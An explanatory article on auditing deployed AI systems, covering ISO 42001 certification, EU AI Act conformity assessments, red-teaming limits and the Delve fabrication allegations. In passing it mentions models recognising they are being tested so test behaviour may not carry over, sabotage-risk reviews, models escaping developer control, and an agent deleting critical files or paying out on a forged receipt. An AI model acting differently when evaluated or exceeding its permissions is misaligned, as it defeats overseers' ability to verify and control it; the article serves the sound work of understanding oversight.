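# What a meaningful audit of a deployed AI system checks and what it misses

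## What is an audit of a deployed AI system?

An audit of an AI system examines the system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria and reaches a conclusion that other people can rely on. Auditing is long established in accounting and routine in aviation, food production and medical devices. It is recent in AI, and legislators have begun to require it before anyone has settled how to do it. On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor, with annual audits due from January 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Skadden. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that in September California created a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors.

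*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil-rights nonprofit in Washington, found that people often use auditing, impact assessment, red-teaming, evaluation and assurance interchangeably. A buyer who hears that a chatbot "passed an audit" may picture inspectors testing the chatbot when the auditor only read written policies.

A model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. A deployed AI system is a model in actual use, together with the prompts, tools, data, permissions, safeguards and people around it. Some of these systems are AI agents, which pursue a task over many steps by using tools and acting on their surroundings. An agent depends on its harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and retries.

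### The parts of an audit

*Guidelines for auditing management systems*, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in 2026, defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process in which the auditor gathers objective evidence and judges how far the auditee, the organisation under examination, fulfils the audit criteria. Any part of this process can fail while the rest is sound, so this section takes the parts one at a time, using the Illinois law as the example.

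An audit begins with a claim that the auditor examines. Leading AI developers in Illinois must publish a framework that explains how they will manage catastrophic risks, and the auditor examines the claim that the company follows its framework. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) summarises the law's definition of a catastrophe as mass casualties or property damage to which a model materially contributes by helping with weapons, attacking autonomously or escaping its developer's control.

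The criterion is the standard against which an auditor judges the claim. It can come from laws, technical standards, contracts or a company's own policies. In Illinois the criterion is the company's own framework, so a company with a lax framework can pass. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for auditing the developers of the most capable models, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) imagine a company that claims only to have thought about safety before release. Verifying that claim is worth little, so they want auditors to apply outside standards as well. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, expects suitable criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Rules that a company wrote for itself are most likely to fall short on completeness and neutrality.

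The scope of an audit is the set of sites, departments, activities and months it covers. For an AI system, the scope also has to specify the version, because companies change prompts, filters and models all the time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

ISO defines audit evidence as records, statements of fact and other information that is relevant to the audit criteria and verifiable. Auditors have limited time, so they work from samples, and the quality of the sampling limits how much confidence their conclusion deserves. For an AI system, the evidence might include test scores, board minutes, staff interviews, user complaints or transcripts. A transcript records an agent's actions, tool results and, where the company keeps it, written reasoning in one run. The evidence an assessor can gather depends heavily on access. Black-box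 access only allows an assessor to send inputs and see outputs. White-box access allows an assessor to inspect the model's internal workings, such as its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and its activations (the values it computes while handling an input).

The auditor compares the evidence with the criteria to produce findings, then draws a conclusion from them. Auditors in other industries also state how sure they are, offering either "limited" assurance or the stronger "reasonable" assurance. Neither is a guarantee. Financial auditing has long struggled with what Brundage and colleagues call an "expectations gap," in which the public believes that a clean audit rules out fraud, while auditors have a more modest mandate.

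An assurance engagement, as ICAEW describes it, involves three parties: the practitioner who does the work, the party responsible for the information, and the intended users who rely on the report. At least one user must be someone other than the responsible party, but that user can belong to the same company, as when a board commissions a check on management. Outside readers may see less than the board does, because some contracts give the audited company a redaction right, the power to remove information from the auditor's published report. Those readers have to trust the company not to remove anything important, as well as trust the auditor's judgement.

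### Who does the examining

ISO classifies audits by the auditor's relation to the organisation being audited. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself. In a second-party audit, someone with an interest in the organisation examines it, typically a customer, such as a hospital inspecting the supplier of its diagnostic software. In a third-party audit, an independent body examines it. This body may be a regulator or a certification body, a firm that audits organisations against a standard, issues certificates, and is itself checked by an accreditation body. Under EU product law, it may be a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated to assess whether products meet legal requirements.

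A third-party assessment is any examination by a body that neither built nor uses the system, whether or not it meets the standard of an audit. The broad term is useful because current proposals vary widely. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, lists audits of particular uses, private bodies that certify models, a government office that approves systems before release, and outsiders embedded within AI companies.

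Bogen treats an assessor's independence as a matter of degree, which depends on who decides what systems the assessor sees, what questions they may ask and what becomes public, so coming from outside the company is not enough to make an assessor independent. Company insiders have little independence by this measure, but their access can make their work very thorough. At the other extreme, some outsiders need no permission at all. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), drawing on work by the AI governance researcher Jakob Mökander, describes a narrow audit in which assessors feed different inputs to a system and study its outputs. Researchers can do this without the developer's cooperation, and it is well suited to gathering evidence of unlawful discrimination. A broad audit also covers the organisation and its processes. The company has to cooperate, but the auditor may then learn why the system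 misbehaves.

### How audits differ from evaluations and red-teaming

An evaluation is a single test or measurement of a model or system, such as a score on 500 medical questions. An audit may use evaluations as evidence. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) distinguishes a test, which provides evidence of behaviour, from an audit, which judges whether that evidence supports a defined claim, given the scope, criteria and assumptions. Suppose the model behind a hospital's chatbot answers 96 per cent of the medical questions correctly. This supports the claim that the chatbot is safe for patients only if someone can show that the hospital runs the same version, that its patients ask similar questions, and that 4 per cent is a tolerable error rate.

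Even a well-documented test has limits. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated that current test suites are large enough to provide some evidence about common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. A model can also recognise that it is probably being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness and is a reason to doubt that its behaviour in the test will carry over to ordinary use.

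Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail. Bogen points out that companies use it for two purposes that call for different designs. A company that wants to discover unforeseen harms needs a broad and varied group of testers who can explore realistic scenarios freely. A company that wants to find out whether a particular safeguard works does better with specialists, an agreed definition of failure and a testing protocol. If three specialists attack a filter for a week without breaking it, the company has learned something about the filter but almost nothing about the harms that nobody thought to look for.

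*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, lists three functions of outside testing: confirming the developer's own assessments, testing its safety claims by other methods, and supplying expertise or capacity that the developer lacks. Confirmation comes closest to auditing. The assessor may rerun the developer's tests, review whether those tests measure the right thing, or follow the whole argument from test results to safety conclusion. Rerunning a badly designed test may produce the same misleading number, while reviewing only the design will miss a fault in the code that ran the test. An assessor who fills a gap in the developer's staff is hardly checking a claim. The Forum places broader AI auditing and regulatory compliance outside the paper's scope.

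### Four possible objects

An auditor can examine four things: the organisation, its documents, the model, or the system in use. Auditors of the organisation usually examine its management system, which is the set of policies, roles, procedures and records it uses to control an activity. The documents describe how the system works and what tests it has passed. An auditor can also test the model separately from any product. Only an examination of the system in use covers the model and product together, as customers use them.

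A good result on one of these objects is weak evidence about the next. Imagine a retailer that lets an AI agent handle refunds. An auditor confirms that the company has a sensible policy requiring a human to approve any refund above £200. The technical file accurately describes the approval step as designed. The model turns down every fraudulent request in a thousand test conversations. Then an engineer, trying to clear a backlog, gives the live agent a payment account with no limit. A customer sends a forged receipt, and the agent accepts it and refunds £5,000. The findings on the policy, the file and the tests were all correct, but nobody had checked the live system's permissions.

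Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, in which someone examines a part and draws a conclusion about the whole. They describe several ways this can happen. An auditor may examine the company's lowest-risk product but not a riskier internal tool. The test settings may differ from those in production. Safe components can also form an unsafe system, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat becomes part of an agent that chains many actions together. The error can also overstate risk, since strong controls can keep the risk from a model with worrying tendencies low.

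*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) takes conditions for audits from aerospace certification. Auditors must be independent and external, follow a standard through a traceable process, and test at the level where a fault would occur, so system-level faults call for system-level tests. AI practice is a long way from this. The paper cites a finding by Rismani and others that 57.3 per cent of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3 per cent the full system. That figure counts available measures, not completed audits, so it doesn't show how auditors use them. But the literature on audits also tends to neglect the full system. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and found 58 that took the integration of AI systems seriously as something to audit. Nearly two-thirds of the 58 proposed or conceptualised a method instead of applying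 an existing one. Even among the 58, some papers examined the model instead of the system. One set out to audit systems that classify melanoma but measured only model-level quantities such as sensitivity, the share of true cases that a model detects.

### The failures that audits should catch

People who commission, require or read audits hope to catch six sorts of failure:

- Discrimination, as when a hiring tool gives lower scores to equally qualified applicants of one sex or ethnic group.
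- Wrong or dangerous output, such as false medical information, faulty code, or conversation that encourages self-harm.
- Misuse by users, who may turn a system to fraud, cyberattacks or work on weapons.
- Security breaches, including the theft of customer data or model weights and tampering with the system itself.
- Agentic failures, meaning harmful or unauthorised outcomes that arise from an agent's sequence of actions and not from a single answer. An agent that permanently deletes critical files while tidying a disk is an example.
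- False claims by the developer about what the system does, how the company tested it or which safeguards are running.

Brundage and colleagues use a shorter list of four risk categories: intentional misuse, unintended system behaviour, information security, and "emergent social phenomena" such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They checked the list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms, and report that it covered everything except incidents without very significant harm and incidents outside frontier AI. They define frontier AI as general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best. The second exception is a large one for deployed systems, because a simple program that ranks job applicants is not frontier AI but can still discriminate against thousands of people.

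False claims differ from the other items on the list because they can make the evidence for all the others unreliable. An auditor who works from documents and demonstrations that the developer chose will often notice an honest mistake, but deliberate deception is harder to detect. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. They think that audits at the two lower levels are less likely to detect deception, and that the two higher levels are not yet feasible.

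### The main practices

Several practices are called audits or serve the same purpose. ISO 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems. In a conformity assessment, a provider shows that a product meets legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. Some laws require bias audits of hiring tools or regular audits of large online platforms. High-access outside assessments are the newest practice. Brundage and colleagues say one of the first was a review by METR, an independent evaluator, of the AI developer Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

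| Practice | Usual object | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 certification | The organisation | Policies, records and interviews, by sample |
| EU conformity assessment | The documents for a high-risk system and the provider's quality management | Technical documentation, the provider's test results, quality records |
| Legally required bias audit | The outputs of a tool in use | Selection or scoring rates for different groups |
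| Legally required platform audit | The organisation and its live service | Internal documents, interviews, data and tests |
| Red-team or evaluation report | The model, sometimes with a harness | Scores, transcripts and successful attacks |
| High-access outside assessment | The model and the developer's case for its safety | Internal documents, non-public test results, staff interviews |

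## What does an ISO 42001 certificate vouch for?

A company with an ISO 42001 certificate has convinced a certification body that it runs a working management system for AI. The certificate covers the organisation and not its products, so the certification body may never have tested the company's chatbot. Certification is voluntary, but the German certification body DQS reports that customers increasingly expect suppliers to document how they govern AI. *ISO 42001* (Sigman, 2025), an overview by a manager at the certification body Schellman, reports that Microsoft requires the certificate from certain suppliers whose AI uses carry high risks.

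### What the standard asks of a company

ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2023) applies to any organisation that provides or uses products or services that include AI, from a sole trader to a public authority. Its requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which follow the same order as ISO's standards for quality and information security.

To get a certificate, the retailer with the refund agent would have to meet clauses 4 to 10 of the standard. Clause 4 requires it to establish what its AI systems are for, who has a stake in them and whether it is their producer, provider, user or several of these, and then to set the boundary of the management system. Clause 5 makes top management responsible for an AI policy and for assigning responsibilities. Clause 6 covers planning. The retailer must assess the risks, decide how to treat them, set objectives and plan an impact assessment, which is a formal study of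 how its AI affects individuals, groups and societies. Clause 7 covers resources, skilled staff and document control. Clause 8 requires the retailer to carry out its plans. Clause 9 requires it to monitor the results, audit itself and review the whole system at management level, and clause 10 requires it to correct failures.

An annex lists controls, which are measures for limiting a risk. Sigman counts 38 of them under nine objectives. DQS lists the nine areas: AI policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the life cycle of AI systems, data, information for stakeholders, use of AI systems, and relations with suppliers and customers. The retailer doesn't have to adopt all 38. It writes a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies each inclusion or exclusion. It can also add its own controls. ISO acknowledges in a note to its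 definition of a control that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect."

The standard sets no pass mark for a model's behaviour, such as a maximum error rate or a list of requests that a chatbot must refuse. The organisation sets its own AI objectives, consistent with its own policy, and certification auditors must determine whether it achieved them. *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), from India's accreditation body, NABCB, reproduces the rules that require this. Suppose the retailer aims to keep wrongly approved refunds below 1 per cent, while a competitor aims only for below 10. The retailer could receive a finding for reaching 3 per cent, even though the competitor could reach 9 per cent and receive none.

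ISO could not easily have borrowed a threshold from elsewhere. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, from the AIQI Consortium, an industry group, acknowledges that no widely adopted standard fully addresses drift (change in a model's performance over time) when a company retrains a model or switches technology.

### From application to certificate

The initial audit has two stages. In *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* (2025), Jenelle Tamura of the certifier Schellman writes that auditors typically spend a day or two on Stage 1, reading the scope, the policies, the methods for assessing risks and impacts, and the Statement of Applicability. They then tell the company about any weak points, which it usually has four to 12 weeks to fix before Stage 2.

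Stage 2 lasts from three days to more than nine. The auditors look at operation and, in the wording that NABCB reproduces, must confirm that the client "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures." They must gather evidence by interviewing people, observing activities and reviewing records. They may go further, but the list of required methods does not include testing a model.

Tamura describes the initial audit as a full assessment of the controls in scope. This means auditors look at every control but only a sample of the records. At the retailer, an auditor might read the refund policy, interview the manager in charge, and pull 25 large refunds from the log. If all 25 have approvals, the auditor has good evidence that staff follow the policy. But if the engineer opened the unlimited account only last week, for a different queue of requests, those 25 records would not show it.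 The auditor could ask to see the agent's live permissions, but might not think to. The audit report must include a disclaimer that the auditors relied on sampling.

A company can declare some material, such as source code or raw data, too sensitive to show. The certification body then decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without that material, and must refuse if it can't. In many cases it probably can. An auditor checking whether the company reviews its code, for example, needs the review records more than the code, though the records don't establish whether the reviewers were right.

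When auditors find that the company doesn't meet a requirement, they record a nonconformity. If it is major, the company must fix it and the certification body must verify the fix before issuing a certificate. If it is minor, an acceptable plan to fix it is enough, so a newly certified company may still have known faults. People who took no part in the audit make the final decision on certification.

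The time available for all this depends mainly on how many people at the company do AI-related work. *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a guide from the audit firm Sensiba, gives estimates that it attributes to ISO/IEC 42006, ISO's rules for certification bodies. The estimates are in auditor days, so two auditors working for three days use six.

| People in AI-related work | AI producer | AI developer or provider | AI user | Several roles |
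|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 46–65 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 9 | 17.5 |

A producer with 175 such people gets less than three times the audit time of a producer with ten. Headcount is also a poor guide to how much harm a system could do. Eight people can build an agent that serves a million customers, and the audit estimate for a team that size starts at five days. Certification bodies must also consider complexity and risk, so the final figure may be higher.

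The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which takes about a third as long as the initial audit and often covers only a sample of the controls. They look at complaints, changes, the company's internal audits and what it did about earlier findings. A full recertification audit is due before the certificate expires. The certification body normally agrees audit dates with the client in advance, but it can visit at short notice to investigate a complaint.

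Between visits, the company must report anything that may affect its management system's ability to meet the standard. The rules list changes of ownership, key managers, address or scope, and major changes to procedures as examples. Replacing the model is not among the examples, although it would affect the refund agent's behaviour more than a change of address. A conscientious company might report the new model anyway, or its own procedures might require it to reassess the risks. An auditor may check whether it did so up to a year later.

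### Who checks the certification body

Anyone can print a certificate, so accreditation is supposed to give buyers a reason to trust the firm that issued it. Sigman explains that an accreditation body watches a certification body carry out an audit, reviews its procedures and the competence of its staff, and repeats this every year. For example, Schellman certifies Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) accredits Schellman, according to AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs*. Unaccredited certificates also exist. Sigman recalls an organisation that claimed to be the first to hold ISO 42001 certification before ISO had published even the final draft.

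Certification bodies for every kind of management system follow the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published in July 2025, adds requirements specific to AI, and accreditation bodies can assess certification bodies against it. Schellman (2024) had announced its accreditation by ANAB ten months earlier, so some accredited certificates are older than the rules on what an AI auditor should know. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service did not accredit its first certification body for this work, the British body BSI, until November 2025, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025).

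NABCB's checklist requires each auditor to have a university-level education or equivalent training, at least four years' work in information technology or data protection, at least one year related to AI systems, and 24 hours of training that includes audits of AI management systems. Each must also have spent at least ten days auditing management systems, or taken part in three such audits, within the past five years. Those audits need not have concerned AI. For up to two years after the year of publication, even the leader of an audit team can count three information-security audits in place of three AI ones. The team as a whole must know about bias, data quality, impact assessment, software development and machine learning.

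These requirements are sensible for an auditor who checks whether a company assessed its risks and acted on the assessment, but weak for one who has to judge the assessment's quality. An auditor with one year of AI experience may find it hard to tell a company's specialists that their safety tests measure the wrong thing, though the certification body can bring in technical experts to advise.

ISO/IEC 42006 is stricter about conflicts of interest, although the client still pays the certification body's fee. A certification body may not advise its client on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out the client's internal audits, whatever they are called, or outsource the certification work.

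### Reading a certificate

Automation Anywhere, a Californian company that sells automation software, holds an ISO 42001 certificate that runs from October 2025 to October 2028. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) covers all the AI-based automation products and services the company delivers to customers, including products based on AI agents, models it built itself, and its use of outside language models through Microsoft's, Google's and Amazon's clouds. The certificate lists one site, the headquarters in San Jose, and departments from data science and cloud security to legal and procurement.

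The scope statement lists Automation Anywhere as an AI provider and AI user but not as an AI producer, although the scope includes homegrown models and ISO counts developers as producers. There may be a good reason for the omission, but a customer who cares how the company builds its models should ask what it is. Auditors could also examine how Automation Anywhere selects and controls the outside language models, but the certificate doesn't cover the companies that trained them.

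A-LIGN also identifies the Statement of Applicability it relied on, version 1.2 of 4 June 2025. Certification bodies must give the version on the certificate but don't have to attach the document, so a reader can tell that the company justified its choice of controls but not which controls it chose. Certification bodies must keep almost everything else from the audit confidential unless the client publishes it. On request, an outsider can obtain a certificate's status, standard and scope, and the client's location.

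A-LIGN's small print states that the certificate shall "in no way imply" that the company has certified products, processes or services. ISO/IEC 42006 requires a related notice that the certificate does not authorise anyone to label a product. By contrast, BSI's marketing brochure *AI management system certification* (2025) promises that a certificate "demonstrates ethical AI practices." The same brochure advertises algorithm auditing and dataset testing as separate services, which are closer to what a buyer needs to find out how a model behaves.

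Other scope statements are narrower. In November 2024, AWS announced a certificate for its Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe services. Microsoft lists Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Business Chat. Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023* lists its AI platform, Slack AI and Agentforce, its product for building agents. The standard has little guidance specific to agents, however. Schellman's Desai says in Accounting Today's *Schellman takes the lead as an AI watchdog* that "none of these frameworks talk about agentic AI."

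A supplier's certificate doesn't extend to its customers. If a bank builds a loan adviser on Amazon Bedrock, it can't rely on Amazon's certificate for the adviser. AWS tells customers that they remain responsible for defining their own scope, putting controls in place and showing auditors that they conform to the standard.

Scope matters because the company chooses it. The AIQI Consortium confirms that an organisation can seek certification for a single department. Certification bodies must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, which should stop the retailer from certifying its refund agent while leaving out the payments team. But the retailer doesn't have to include the refund agent at all, and could instead certify the assistant that recommends shoes. Schellman finds that organisations generally build their scope around customer-facing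 systems, since it is usually customers who ask for the certificate. A program that ranks the company's own job applicants could easily be left out, because applicants are in no position to ask for one.

### Does certification prevent failures?

Certifiers' promotional material is a weak guide to what a certificate shows. BSI promises in its brochure that the standard will significantly reduce legal and reputational risk, but gives no figures. AWS passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings, which is evidence that it kept its management system in order. The result is much weaker evidence about how often the four services gave harmful answers, because the auditors did not have to measure that.

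A convincing study would compare incidents at certified and uncertified companies before and after certification. It would also have to account for the fact that careful companies are probably more likely to seek certification, or it would overstate certification's effect. Such a study is still hard to do because the standard is new. ISO published it in December 2023, and no certificate Schellman issued under its September 2024 accreditation has yet completed a three-year cycle.

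The speed at which some companies obtain certificates gives some reason for doubt. The consultancy E Com Security Solutions advertises that all its ISO 42001 clients gained certification at the first attempt, and that its service typically takes two weeks, from gap analysis to support during the Stage 2 audit. Tamura's usual interval between the two audit stages is by itself longer than that. The advertisement may exaggerate, and a company with good information-security management may need few new procedures. But Stage 2 auditors are supposed to use a management system's records to judge how well it works, and a two-week-old system has very few. The AIQI Consortium adds that a new company may be able to gain certification before it is fully operational if it can show suitable procedures, policies and governance structures. Its certificate would then mostly concern what the company intends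 to do.

### The Delve affair

Auditors who rely on records also need those records to be genuine. In 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, of supplying fabricated evidence to its customers. Delve uses AI agents to collect evidence, write reports and monitor gaps, and promised to cut the work from months or weeks to days. According to *The Delve Scandal* in the magazine Inc., Delve's co-founder told the magazine that the company had more than 1,000 customers in over 50 countries by January.

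The accuser, writing as deepdelver in *Delve*, reports working for one of those customers. In this account, an email told a few hundred clients that their audit reports were fraudulent and that Delve had exposed them in a public spreadsheet. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), by the security research firm IANS, summarises the allegations that Delve fabricated evidence for two kinds of security assessment, ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2, and steered customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the results. SOC 2 is an American scheme in which accountants report on a company's controls.

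Delve denies the allegations, saying that it issues no compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates. The allegations come from an anonymous source and do not establish that any particular report was false. They concern security, not ISO 42001, although Delve lists that standard among the frameworks it supports.

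The dispute over templates is still directly relevant to AI certification. A company can harmlessly use a blank form for the minutes of a risk meeting, but a form with the discussion already filled in, for a meeting that never took place, is a fabrication. Fabricated minutes can look the same as real ones, so an auditor who reads only the file will miss them. An auditor can detect them by asking the people named in the minutes what they decided and why, then following one decision into the live system, though this takes time. IANS warns that if the certifications do prove flawed, the companies that relied on them may be liable.

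### The case for the standard

ISO claims only that an organisation conforming to the standard "can generate evidence of its responsibility and accountability." Such evidence is useful for many purposes. A company that has never listed its AI systems cannot tell an auditor which of them to test, and if nobody owns a system, nobody has to answer for a bad test result. The standard requires a company to name the people responsible, write down the risks it has identified and the measures it has taken, assess the effects on people outside the company, and keep records of what went wrong. An outside auditor checks every year whether the company is still doing these things. Small firms can afford certification, since the initial audit of a small team that only uses AI takes an estimated three and a half auditor days.

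Certification does not establish compliance with the EU's AI Act, as DQS points out. According to a note in the general rules for certification audits, such an audit "is not a legal compliance audit." But ISO did intend the certificate to support other assessments. It confirms that ISO/IEC 42006 can form part of a wider scheme for certifying AI products, in which the product assessor can use the management-system certificate instead of repeating the same checks.

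An investigator who came to the retailer after the £5,000 refund would want to know who owned the agent, which limits the company had approved, when the engineer opened the new account and whether anyone reviewed the change. If the company had kept its management system honestly, it could answer most of these questions in an afternoon and show where its procedure for changes had failed.

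## What does a conformity assessment under the EU AI Act examine?

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment of each high-risk AI system before anyone sells or uses it. Unlike ISO 42001 certification, the assessment checks a particular system against requirements in the law. The provider is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. If a retailer buys recruitment software, for example, the retailer is the deployer and the software firm is the provider.

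No provider has had to complete a conformity assessment under the EU AI Act yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026 and August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems with sensitive uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For now, the evidence on how well these assessments will work comes from the text of the law and the older product rules on which the EU modelled them.

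Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly. If a vendor launches a CV-ranking tool in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, the vendor never has to assess it. Few vendors leave software unchanged for long, so the exemption will probably cover fewer systems over time. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

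### Which systems are high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two categories of high-risk AI. The first is AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where product law requires a third-party assessment. Software that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans would normally fall into this category. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

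Classification therefore depends much more on what a system is for than on how much it can do unsupervised. If the retailer with the refund agent operated in the EU, the program that ranks its job applicants would need a conformity assessment. The refund agent would not need one because it falls into none of the eight areas, even though it can pay out £5,000 on a forged receipt.

Keeping a human in the process does not change the classification, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the draft guidelines. But a provider can classify an Annex III system as not high-risk if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a preparatory task. The provider has to document this reasoning and register the system. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that much then depends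 on the quality of the provider's own assessment, which the authorities can overrule later.

### Most providers assess themselves

For high-risk AI systems in seven of the eight areas in Annex III, the provider must use a procedure called internal control, which involves no outside assessor (a "notified body"), according to the European Commission's *Article 43*, a page in its online edition of the Act.

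Biometric systems are the exception. The provider of a face-recognition system may choose between internal control and a notified body if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which are European technical standards officially recognised by the EU for this purpose. If the standards don't exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, it must use a notified body unless it has applied substitute specifications from the Commission.

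For AI in regulated products, the provider follows the procedure in the relevant product law. Some of these laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards, and the Omnibus confirms that adding high-risk AI to a product does not remove this option. To use it, the manufacturer must also have applied standards, or the Commission's substitutes for them, that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

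| System | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| CV ranking, exam marking, credit scoring and other uses in seven areas of Annex III | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric identification, biometric categorisation, emotion recognition | A notified body, or the provider if it has fully applied recognised standards or specifications | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in medical devices, lifts, toys and some other regulated products | A notified body or the manufacturer, depending on the product law | 2 August 2028 |
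| Refund agents and most customer-service chatbots | Nobody, unless the intended purpose is high-risk | Not applicable |

According to a recital to the Act, outside assessment should stay narrow "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers had limited experience with this kind of risk. The Commission can later extend it to the other seven areas, but must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

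*Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* requires the provider to make three checks. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the Act's requirements. It also verifies that the design process and the plans for monitoring the system after sale are consistent with that documentation.

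The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking. ISO calls this kind of self-assessment a first-party audit. Annex VI does not require the assessors to be independent of the team that built the system, and no outsider has to read the file before the product goes on sale. A conscientious provider may still assess the system better than an outsider could, because it has all the data and can ask the engineers, but a careless one can repeat its design mistakes in the assessment.

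### What the assessor examines

The assessment starts with the quality management system. The European Commission's *Article 17* lists 13 elements the system must include. These include procedures for design and data management, testing before, during and after development, risk management, monitoring after sale, reporting serious incidents, and managing modifications. The provider must also name who is responsible for each element. Much of this resembles ISO 42001, except that the system must ensure compliance with the Act. Smaller companies may scale the system to their size.

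Annex IV of the Act requires the technical documentation to cover the system's intended purpose, architecture, training data, known limitations, risk management, human oversight and any changes the provider has already planned. It must also contain the test procedures, the measures of accuracy, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. For the CV-ranking program, an assessor should be able to see from the file what data the vendor trained it on, how often it ranked suitable applicants too low, and whether this happened more often to women or to older people.

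Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It sets no general threshold, since an error rate that is acceptable for sorting summer job applications might be unacceptable for reading brain scans. The provider must declare the system's accuracy levels in the instructions for use, so a deployer can at least compare them with its own results. Robustness includes resilience to errors and faults, and cybersecurity includes protection against attempts to manipulate the training data or cause errors with crafted inputs.

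Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too readily, override its output and stop it. An assessor can check that the recruitment software has an override button and clear warnings. Whether a recruiter with a heavy workload will use the button depends on the deployer, which has a separate duty to assign competent people to oversee the system.

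Article 12 requires the system to automatically log events that help people identify risks, monitor its operation and trace what happened. It does not require a full transcript of an AI agent's run. A log might record that an agent changed a file at 14:02 without preserving the instruction, tool result or written reasoning that led to the change.

When a notified body is involved, it can examine more than the documents. The European Commission's *Annex VII* gives it full access to the training, validation and testing data where relevant and necessary for its work. It can require the provider to supply more evidence or run more tests, and if those tests don't satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself. It can access the trained model and its parameters only after exhausting all other reasonable means of checking and submitting a reasoned request. If the system fails, the notified body must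 refuse the certificate, and if the training data was the problem, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

These powers are much stronger than an ISO 42001 auditor's, but a notified body need not run its own tests if it is satisfied with the provider's. After issuing the certificate, it must periodically audit the quality management system, and may run further tests on the AI system during those audits. It has a right to enter the premises where the provider designs, develops and tests the system, but Annex VII gives it no equivalent right to enter a customer's premises, where it could observe how the system behaves in use.

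Notified bodies may also lack the competence to assess some systems. Under the Omnibus, each notified body's designation must use a list of codes to specify which technologies the body may assess. "Agentic AI" shares a code with all other emerging technologies that the rest of the list doesn't cover.

### What harmonised standards add

A phrase like "appropriate accuracy" is hard to audit. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are supposed to turn such phrases into requirements that an engineer can meet and an assessor can check. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, so authorities must assume the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

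The standards are late, and in July 2026 the Omnibus gave their delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, describes the draft standard for quality management, prEN 18286, which translates Article 17 into controls that organisations can implement and audit. CMS explains that the standard will confer the presumption of conformity only once the standards bodies have adopted it and the Official Journal has cited it. Even then, the presumption will cover only a provider's quality management, and the provider will still have to show that its product is accurate, robust and open to human oversight.

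An ISO 42001 certificate does not give a system the presumption of conformity, because the EU has not cited that international standard for this purpose. The difference matters because the Act protects other people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whatever objectives a company sets for itself. The certificate is still useful preparation, since many of the same records will also serve for the conformity assessment.

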